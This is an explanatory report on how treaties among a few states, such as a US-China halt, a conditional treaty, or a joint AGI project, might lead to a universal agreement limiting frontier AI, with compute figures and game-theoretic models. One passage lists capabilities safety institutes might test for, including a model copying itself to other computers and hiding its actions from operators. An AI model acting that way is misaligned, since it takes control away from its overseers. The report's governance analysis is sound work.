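# Bilateral and Plurilateral AI Treaties as Stepping Stones to a Universal Agreement

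## What are bilateral, plurilateral and universal AI treaties?

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states on how they, and the companies operating in them, may develop or use artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several such treaties since 2023. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work and that its makers might be unable to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Californian nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, a figure it reports as common among experts, would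 justify a halt. It adds that a state could want one for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful systems.

Under some of these proposals, a few countries, usually including the United States and China, would join first, and the rest of the world would join later.

### Two states, a few, or nearly all

A bilateral treaty has two parties. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A plurilateral treaty, which some writers call minilateral, has a limited group of parties. For example, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement binds only the WTO members that choose to join it. "Multilateral" is a broader term for any treaty with three or more parties, so it covers both the procurement agreement and the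 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has about 170 parties but which the United States has not joined. A universal treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, is open to every state and has nearly all of them as parties.

Which states join an AI treaty matters more than how many do. A treaty with 190 members that lacked the United States or China would look universal but leave out much of frontier AI. A universal AI agreement therefore needs the states able to develop the most capable systems, as well as nearly all others.

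A treaty that starts with only a few states may still allow others to join. The INF Treaty had no clause that let a third state become a party. The Antarctic Treaty began in 1959 with twelve states, and any member of the United Nations may accede to it, which means joining a treaty that others negotiated. Members of the North Atlantic Treaty may invite another European state to join, but only by unanimous agreement. A state can also join a treaty without gaining a share in running it. Scher and colleagues want worldwide membership for their agreement, but they would have an executive council of the United States and China govern it at first, with room to add others.

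### Treaties and political statements

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. The parties must perform it in good faith, and a party that breaks it violates international law. A political statement records what governments intend or support, and a government that ignores one may damage its reputation but breaks no law.

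On 21 September 2026, the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, released a statement of this kind. It called for AI to remain under human direction and control, for developers to test systems before release, and for UN members to explore a new international institution. According to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, 20 countries and the European Union endorsed the statement, while the United States, China and India did not.

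News reports often blur the stage between a statement and a working treaty. A state that signs a treaty usually still has to ratify it, which means formally consenting to it under its own constitutional procedures. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Lawyers commonly describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

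The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, explains that the Vienna Convention already bars signatories from defeating the treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the article reports, describes the convention at this stage as "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mainly a signal.

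Ratifying this convention would not limit frontier AI. OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, a South Korean report from September 2026, points out that the convention has no provision for monitoring AI research and development. China also cannot join yet, because only Council of Europe members and the outside states that helped draft the text can join now. Any other state needs an invitation, which can come only after the convention enters into force.

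### Why proposals aim at computing power

A treaty that limits frontier AI needs something inspectors can measure. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, which takes a very large amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training requires data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are information that anyone who has them can copy, but compute comes from expensive, specialised physical chips, and frontier training takes thousands of them.

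The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 1,000 H100s need about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 H100s to finish in the same time. A site with that many chips draws more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a utility company or a satellite.

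The supply chain is also narrow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Inspectors who watched a few factories could track most new chips from the start. For similar reasons, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends a compute threshold above which developers would face audits and rigorous oversight.

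Algorithms improve, though, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today, and a fixed compute threshold will become less strict in effect. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as chips. Chips already in circulation are harder to control than new ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the peak performance of one H100.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. With this much uncertainty, the parties to a treaty could not take each other's existing stocks on trust and would first need a serious effort to find the chips.

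### Who has the compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) presents a dataset of large AI computing clusters. In March 2025, the United States hosted around 75 percent of the total performance in the dataset and China around 15 percent. China's share had risen to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether that rise was real or came from thin coverage.

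A newer estimate counts chips instead of clusters. Using customs records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two studies measure different things, so the gap between 15 and 10 percent doesn't show that China's share fell. The American share of new supply seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly numbers, reports a share of 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

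Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working with an earlier set of Epoch data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little reliable information on China's computing infrastructure is public. A data centre's location also doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it, since a company can own a data centre abroad and rent it to customers anywhere. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* attributes 90 percent of global computing power to American and Chinese technology, compared with 82 percent when Epoch's shares by location are added together. American and Chinese firms' facilities in other countries may explain the difference.

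Going by the location figures, a treaty between the United States and China would cover roughly four fifths of the world's AI compute. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If 18 percent of that is in third countries, they hold about 3 million, or thirty times the 100,000 chips in the example of a very large training run. Those chips are spread among many owners in many countries, and few owners could gather enough for such a run. Even so, a two-state treaty would have to deal with the third countries quite soon.

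### Limiting AI or building it together

The term "AI treaty" covers two different kinds of agreement. The first limits what the parties may develop. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay from June 2026, calls for the simplest limit, an international ban. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes a conditional limit, under which the parties could keep developing AI until their safety institutes judged that it was too close to escaping human control, and would then halt unsafe training. The second kind of agreement sets up a joint project in which the parties develop advanced AI together so that they don't have to race each other.

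The objections to a limit are mostly about what the parties would lose and whether they can trust each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets through inspections. A state that cheated while the others complied could gain a great deal.

A joint project partly addresses this, since no party has to stop. Scher and colleagues reject the idea because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligent system act reliably on human values. A political objection is that if the project succeeded, its members would own the most powerful technology in the world, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. A limit would leave outsiders less dependent, although the founding members might still control who gets chips.

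Either kind of treaty could come with a promise to share the benefits of AI with states that lag behind or stay out of the race. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how states might bind their AI systems to treaty texts, lists such sharing among the aims of future agreements. It also warns that the promises may be hard to enforce later.

### The stepping-stone argument

A first step can be small in its subject as well as in its membership. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a forum essay, compares many current proposals to the Antarctic Treaty, which was the first treaty to deal with nuclear weapons but kept them out of only one continent. The annotations to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allow that governments might prefer to begin with measures that do not yet shut down AI research. The stepping-stone argument is about membership.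 It claims that a treaty among a few states makes a later universal agreement more likely or better, and it rests on three premises:

1. A few states can agree sooner than all of them can.
2. Their agreement restrains enough of the danger to be worth having while others stay outside.
3. Other states will then join, on terms they find acceptable.

Scher and colleagues hold a version of all three. They think an agreement stays more flexible when few parties have to approve a change. They are less confident than one might expect about how much danger a small group could restrain. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would last until the next developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. By their estimate, the members would have about that long to bring in the other states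 or stop them by other means.

They expect nearly all states to join. Security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses would attract them, and economic sanctions could follow if those incentives weren't enough. Sanctions make states more likely to join but make it less clear that they find the terms acceptable, so the third premise could be only partly true.

The contrary view is that the small treaty becomes a substitute for the universal one. Founding members who feel safe have less reason to bargain with outsiders, and each new voting member would dilute their votes. Outsiders may refuse rules they had no part in writing, or form a group of their own. Trade economists have disagreed over the same issue since the early 1990s, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade deals were building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to worldwide free trade.

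Existential Risk Observatory argues that once the most powerful states have signed, they have an interest in making sure that nobody builds uncontrollable AI elsewhere. That seems right, but it doesn't necessarily give them an interest in admitting other states. If the founding members can stop outsiders by withholding chips, they can keep the treaty closed.

Some writers would reverse the order. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes that states first adopt a global convention that sets out shared goals and a decision-making process. Protocols on the most urgent matters, including public safety and security, would accompany it. Every state would be included from the beginning, and the hard limits would depend on what such a large group could agree to write into the protocols.

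## What would a treaty among a few states contain?

Proposals for a small first treaty differ on which states should write it. One draft assigns the task to the United States and China, and another to the United States and its allies. Under other proposals, middle powers, states with influence but little frontier AI of their own, would begin without either superpower. The conditional treaty differs from all of these mainly in timing, since its halt begins only once AI comes close to escaping human control.

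### A halt run by the United States and China

The most detailed text is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which has fifteen articles with commentary. Its members would form a coalition. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy, and a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would track chips, training and research.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. The developers of many of these models have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments can't stop people from using those models,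 but they could stop large modifications.

These limits are low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and to leave room for better algorithms.

The chip limit follows from the training limit. Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. With 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak performance, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore complete a run that inspectors should have monitored, but a banned run would take so long that it would hardly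 be worth trying. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, to prevent a member from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and developing superintelligence before the others could react.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken the training ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research into much better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across unmonitored sites, and into better AI chips and ways of making them. The Technical Body would divide this research into a prohibited class and a controlled class that governments monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications,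 such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

Both council members would have to agree to every decision, and each could veto the Technical Body. Runs in the monitored range would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For example, a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP could start only if both countries' inspectors signed. The same consensus rule seems to apply to findings of a violation, so the council could not find the United States or China in breach without that state's own vote.

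The council could amend the agreement by itself. Other members could recommend amendments, and the council would circulate its own proposals to them, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed to it. According to the commentary, major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the article itself has no such requirement.

The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, apparently an earlier draft, has the same training limits but a very different governing structure. A conference of all members, with one vote each, would set policy. The council would have fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states the conference elects. It would usually decide by majority, so other states could outvote the United States and China together. Any member could block an amendment. All members would pay toward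 the budget on a scale based on UN contributions, whereas under the newer draft only council members would pay.

The newer rules make the agreement much easier to update, which matters when the technology changes every few months. An amendment that any of 190 states could block would probably never pass. But a state that joined under the newer rules would have no vote, and two other states could change its obligations after it joined.

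Neither draft has an article on how a state joins. This may be an oversight, since both leave many details to annexes and Scher and colleagues clearly want worldwide membership. Without an accession clause, though, a newcomer might need the consent of every member. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can accede to a treaty if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or if all the existing parties consent later.

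Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, because TSMC makes most of the leading chips there but most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest modelling the arrangement on Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

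States would have a strong reason to join, since only members could own or operate large AI clusters and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone else. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how the coalition might grow, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by jointly declaring that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. Other countries could start reporting in the same format. Next, the two would negotiate the limits and test inspection methods. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. Two further stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, its development.

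The common reporting format is the proposal's most practical route for newcomers, because a country could adopt it without joining the treaty. However, the proposal does not limit training until its fourth stage, so starting gradually works only if there is enough time.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until researchers have a record of solving AI safety problems over many years and governments can control misuse, which could take decades. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, it would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such a condition.

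### A halt that waits for a trigger

Governments that doubt the danger are unlikely to accept a halt now. Under Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty, they would only have to agree in advance on what to do once their AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) find the danger too great.

The design has two thresholds. The first, the compute threshold for audits, has a precedent in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that treaty proposals generally favour lower thresholds than legislation does, and describes a proposal in which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. A conditional treaty could use the same procedure to keep its audit threshold up to date.

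The second threshold is a level of danger, which is much harder to define. The institutes might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers, hide its actions from its operators or do AI research without help. A model might be able to do one of these things but not another, so the treaty would have to specify which results require a halt.

The treaty would also have to specify who can trigger a halt. If either the American or the Chinese institute could do so alone, the country that was behind could use the treaty to stop its rival. If both had to agree, the country that was ahead could block a halt, and it would have the most reason to do so just as its models became most powerful. A joint panel with members from other countries might help, but each superpower would then have to accept decisions it could not veto.

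Scher and colleagues object to waiting at all, mainly because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so the warning might come too late. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as what they trained next, which would require far more intrusive inspections. More chips would also spread to more places during the wait.

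A conditional treaty could partly address the last point by requiring members to register and monitor their chips from the start, so that inspectors would be ready when the halt came. It can't really address the first, because it works only if the warning signs appear early enough and are clear enough for governments to act on them. Supporters can reply that an unconditional halt also provides no protection if no government will sign it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

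The conditional treaty would be the easiest of the four designs for most countries to join, because a state with no frontier developers would be promising to stop something it isn't doing. The first signatories might recruit such states, but the treaty would also need a procedure for admitting them. The halt applies to unsafe training, so developers could presumably resume once the institutes were satisfied that a run was safe.

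### A joint project led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The research note includes a draft treaty in plain English, and Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong. It calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" because it modelled the rules on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

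The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It leaves out Taiwan so that China is more likely to join later. China isn't a founder because Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it.

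Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under its supervision. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the US-China draft. The project would pay one or more companies to carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but the aim is to get the project so far ahead of everyone else that it could slow down or pause at dangerous moments.

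Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, although companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

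Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what limits to place on the values that developers give it. Forethought describes two rules for making these decisions. In the main text, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The four chip-industry countries could therefore block a decision if they all opposed it. The draft treaty mentions only the two thirds of the votes. Under that rule, the nine founders could pass a major decision on their own, since they hold 67 percent of the votes. The eight smaller founders together have less than half the votes they would need to block one.

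The draft treaty is also unclear about how to count nonvoting shares. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Forethought presumably doesn't intend this, since it wants real constraints on American power. Any serious draft would need to restore the founders' separate vote.

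Forethought also proposes physical safeguards, in case the United States tries to take over the project after it has built AGI. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

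Unlike the US-China draft, the draft treaty has a procedure for admitting new members. It invites any country, and any company worth more than $1 trillion, to invest and accept the rules. Keeping out a willing applicant would count as a major decision and require two thirds of the votes. New members would get a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips.

Not all of the countries would get much influence. A country needs more than 1 percent of the investment for a seat on the board of governors, and only 23 percent of the equity is on sale, so the board has room for about two dozen newcomers at most. China would probably have to accept a stake less than half the size of the American one. Forethought recognises that its project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict.

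A country could also stay outside the treaty but remain in good standing if it had verifiably not trained models above the ceiling without permission and had not attacked members. In return it would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and promises that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. For most countries, the share of the profits would be small. If about 190 countries divided the equal half of the 10 percent, each would get around 0.03 percent of the equity from that half. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. These terms could make the training limit nearly universal even if most countries never joined.

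The treaty would be interim. Members would have to replace it with a definitive one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can leave a treaty without such a clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

### A coalition without the superpowers

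Forethought expects its project to begin with a few democracies forming a coalition, which would then bargain with the United States. A treaty among middle powers would turn that coalition into an organisation of its own. Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed a treaty of this kind in 2025. The proposed treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, whereas the coalition in Forethought's plan would seek a share in building it.

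Limits on the members' own training would achieve little, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. Middle powers' leverage would have to come from what the superpowers need from them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues add that two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and the two largest are South Korean.

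According to Forethought, such countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States or sell it to China instead. They could also threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or start a rival programme. Forethought concedes that many of these steps are far outside what governments would consider today, but argues that governments might act differently if they believed another country was about to develop AGI and leave them powerless.

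Some of these threats suit a coalition that wants to join a project better than one that wants to stop it. Selling equipment to China would pressure Washington, but it would also help China build the technology that the treaty is supposed to prevent. A rival AI programme would have the same problem. Withholding equipment from both superpowers would be consistent with a halt, but it would take several years to reduce the supply of new chips and would leave millions of existing chips running.

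The members would also have to share the costs. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, it would lose a large part of its most valuable industry while other members lost little. The treaty would therefore need to compensate the countries whose companies gave up the most business, or those countries might not sign.

Voting would be fairly simple among states of similar power but difficult once a superpower wanted to join. The United States is unlikely to accept one vote among twenty, and the second of the two US-China drafts replaced equal votes with a council of two in response to the same problem. Giving a superpower special rights would sacrifice some of the equality that attracted the coalition's first members, but without such rights the superpowers might prefer to negotiate a separate treaty with each other. That treaty would still be a success for a coalition whose only aim was a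 halt, but the coalition's members would have no guaranteed say in it.

### Which designs could reach every state

A route to universal membership needs a procedure for joining, a reason to join, and terms that both the United States and China could accept. None of the four designs clearly has all three. The US-China draft includes both superpowers from the start and gives other states a strong reason to join. Its main legal gap is the lack of an accession clause, which negotiators could add in a paragraph. Forethought's draft treaty already has a working admission procedure, but China may never accept the way it sets shares, and adding a clause would not solve that problem.

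The other two designs depend more on persuasion. A conditional treaty would be easy for most states to sign, but the states that matter most would first have to agree on the trigger. A coalition of middle powers could offer newcomers generous terms from the start and still fail to attract either superpower.

| Design | First members | What it limits or shares | Who decides | How others join | How it ends |
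|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China halt | United States and China | Bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP; limits chips and research | Both council members, by consensus | Worldwide membership is the aim, but there is no accession article | No end date; a state that leaves gives up its large clusters |
| Conditional treaty | The most powerful states | Audits above a compute threshold; a halt if control is at risk | AI safety institutes judge the danger | First signatories might recruit others | Training could resume once it is safe |
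| Intelsat for AGI | United States and eight allies | Joint development; outside training above 10²⁷ FLOP needs approval | Votes by equity, with 52 percent for the United States | By investing and accepting the rules; exclusion takes two thirds of the votes | New arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
| Middle-power coalition | Middle powers, without the United States or China | Members' own AI, and possibly exports that the superpowers need | Probably members as equals | Superpowers would have to join under pressure | Could give way to a treaty that includes the superpowers |

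## Why start with a few states rather than all?

A treaty among a few states is worth signing only if its members gain from restraint even when other states show none. Economists and political scientists worked out when this happens long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. They were studying whaling, pollution and trade, so some of their results may not apply to AI.

### The smallest group that gains

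The basic model comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which examines situations where each person does better by refusing restraint, whatever the others do, yet all of them do better if everyone accepts it. With two people, this is the prisoner's dilemma. For larger groups, Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members end up better off by restraining themselves than if nobody did, even though the rest carry on as before.

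Suppose ten states are developing a dangerous technology. Each state that holds back loses 7 units but gives every state, including itself, 3 units of added safety. If one state holds back alone, it gets 3 − 7 = −4. If two hold back, each gets 6 − 7 = −1. If three hold back, each gets 9 − 7 = 2, so k, the smallest number of states that gain by holding back together, is 3. The other seven states get 9 each and give up nothing. If all ten held back, each would get 30 − 7 = 23.

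Three states would therefore have a reason to sign a treaty, however much they resented the other seven. But each would do better still by secretly breaking it, since it loses 7 through its own restraint and gains only 3. Schelling's k identifies the treaties worth having if the members can hold each other to them.

The value of k, the smallest number of states that can gain from an agreement even if the rest stay out, can change as more states become able to build the technology. Schelling compares a lighthouse with a limit on whaling. A few shipowners can share the cost of a lighthouse and come out ahead, no matter how many other ships use the light. But if enough outsiders hunt whales without limit, those who agree to a limit gain nothing, however many they are. Limits on AI are more like limits on whaling. Research on how to make AI safe is more like the lighthouse, because a few states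 could pay for it and still benefit if everyone else used the results.

Schelling also considered what happens after the first group has formed. In the example, the seven outsiders have 9 each. If three of them also joined, each of the three would get 18 − 7 = 11. Another three could then go from 18 to 20 by joining. The tenth state would not gain by joining, since it would have 27 outside and 23 inside. So the treaty could grow from three members to six and then nine, but only if states joined in groups, because a state deciding by itself would refuse at every stage.

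The first group can be too large. If eight states had signed at the start, the last two would each get 24 by staying out but only 23 if both joined. The example makes precise the worry that a small treaty becomes a substitute for a universal one. The founding members could threaten to dissolve the treaty unless the others joined, but with AI, that would mean threatening to resume a race they themselves consider dangerous. They would probably need some other penalty or reward.

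### When two states cause most of the danger

Real states, unlike those in this example, are not identical. Schelling suggests counting a large participant as a coalition of two ordinary ones, which works if others' choices affect it in proportion to how strongly its own choices affect them. The effect of inequality is easier to see with new numbers.

Suppose that restraint by either of two large states makes every state safer by 6, while restraint by any of eight small states adds only 0.75. A state that holds back still gives up 7. The large states now account for two thirds of the danger. If only those two hold back, each gets 12 − 7 = 5, so a treaty between them is worth signing. A treaty among only the eight small states isn't, because each would get 6 − 7 = −1.

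This is the best theoretical argument for beginning with the United States and China, which host most of the world's AI compute. However, the result depends on how much the leaders give up by restraining themselves, and they have the most to give up. If each large state gave up 13, the two would lose 1 each on their own and would need at least two small states to join them to come out ahead. Willing small states might be easy to find among those with no frontier developers. If such a state gave up less than 0.75, it would gain by joining whatever the others did.

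The political scientist Duncan Snidal applied similar reasoning to world politics in 1985. Many of his colleagues believed that international cooperation required one dominant state and would fade as American power declined. Snidal argued that a few large states could sustain it together without a single leader. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, called his defence of this claim ill-founded but supported the claim with a different model. The exchange did not settle whether two rivals would actually cooperate.

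### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small or shallow

No court or police force can make a powerful state keep a treaty, so staying in has to serve each member's interests. The economist Scott Barrett asked how large a treaty could become under this condition. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), he concluded from two models that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation, explains the first model with a worked example.

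In the example, N identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. If country *i* cuts *qᵢ* and all of them together cut *Q*, the net benefit to country *i* is

*wQ − cqᵢ²/2*

Each unit of pollution that anyone cuts is worth *w* to every country. A country's own costs rise with the square of its cuts, so the next unit costs it *c* times the amount it has already cut. A country acting alone stops at *w/c*, where the next unit would cost more than *w*. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the group. With *m* members, a unit is worth *mw* to the group, so each member cuts *mw/c*. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

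When a country joins as the *m*th member, it cuts more and so do the other members. This raises its benefit by 2(*m* − 1)*w²/c* and its costs by (*m²* − 1)*w²*/2*c*. The added costs grow faster, equalling the added benefit for the third member and exceeding it from the fourth onward. Barrett assumes that a country joins if it would break even, so the stable treaty has three members. The total number of countries, N, doesn't appear in the comparison, so the stable size is the same for ten countries as for 190.

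With ten countries, *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, the payoffs are:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining the three-member treaty and 6,200 by staying out. That treaty achieves only about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. A treaty of all ten countries would be far better for everyone, but any member could raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

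Other assumptions about costs and benefits give different numbers, ranging in the FAO report from no members to every country. But when many countries share the problem, a large treaty is stable only if full cooperation would add little to what they would have done anyway. This is because the only punishment in the model for leaving is that the remaining members cut less. When there are many of them, one departure barely changes how much they want to cut, so the country that left hardly suffers. Barrett reaches the same conclusion with a second model, in which countries deal with each other repeatedly and can't rely on any punishment they would rather renegotiate than carry out.

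Barrett acknowledges that if the countries in the first model are identical and each would prefer to be an outsider, it's unclear which three would sign. Differences between countries help settle this, because those that gain most have a reason to go first.

The pessimism about large numbers of countries matters less for AI than for climate change, since few states can train frontier models. In Barrett's model, if only two countries share a problem, both sign. The model also leaves out trade measures and payments, which treaty designers would certainly use. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. It recommends separate, linked agreements on individual gases. The AI equivalent might be one agreement on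 chips and another on large training runs, so that a dispute over one wouldn't end both.

### Admitting states in sequence

Starting with a few states may also allow stricter rules. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) studies the standards international organisations set for admitting members and the order in which they admit them. In its model, states differ in how strict a policy they want, and the members vote on one policy that applies to all of them.

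Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the model with eleven states. Suppose they vote by simple majority on a ceiling for AI training, and state 1 wants a ceiling of 1, state 2 a ceiling of 2, and so on up to 11. If all eleven vote, they will choose 6, the preference of the state in the middle. If only the first five vote, they will choose 3.

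Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed that decisions need a two-thirds majority, which can protect the founders' choice for a while. Suppose the five founders have set the ceiling at 3 and then admit states 6, 7 and 8. Five of the eight members now want a looser ceiling, but that is less than two thirds, so the ceiling stays. When state 9 joins, six of the nine want to loosen it, which is enough. The founders should therefore make the more reluctant states wait until they are willing to accept strict limits.

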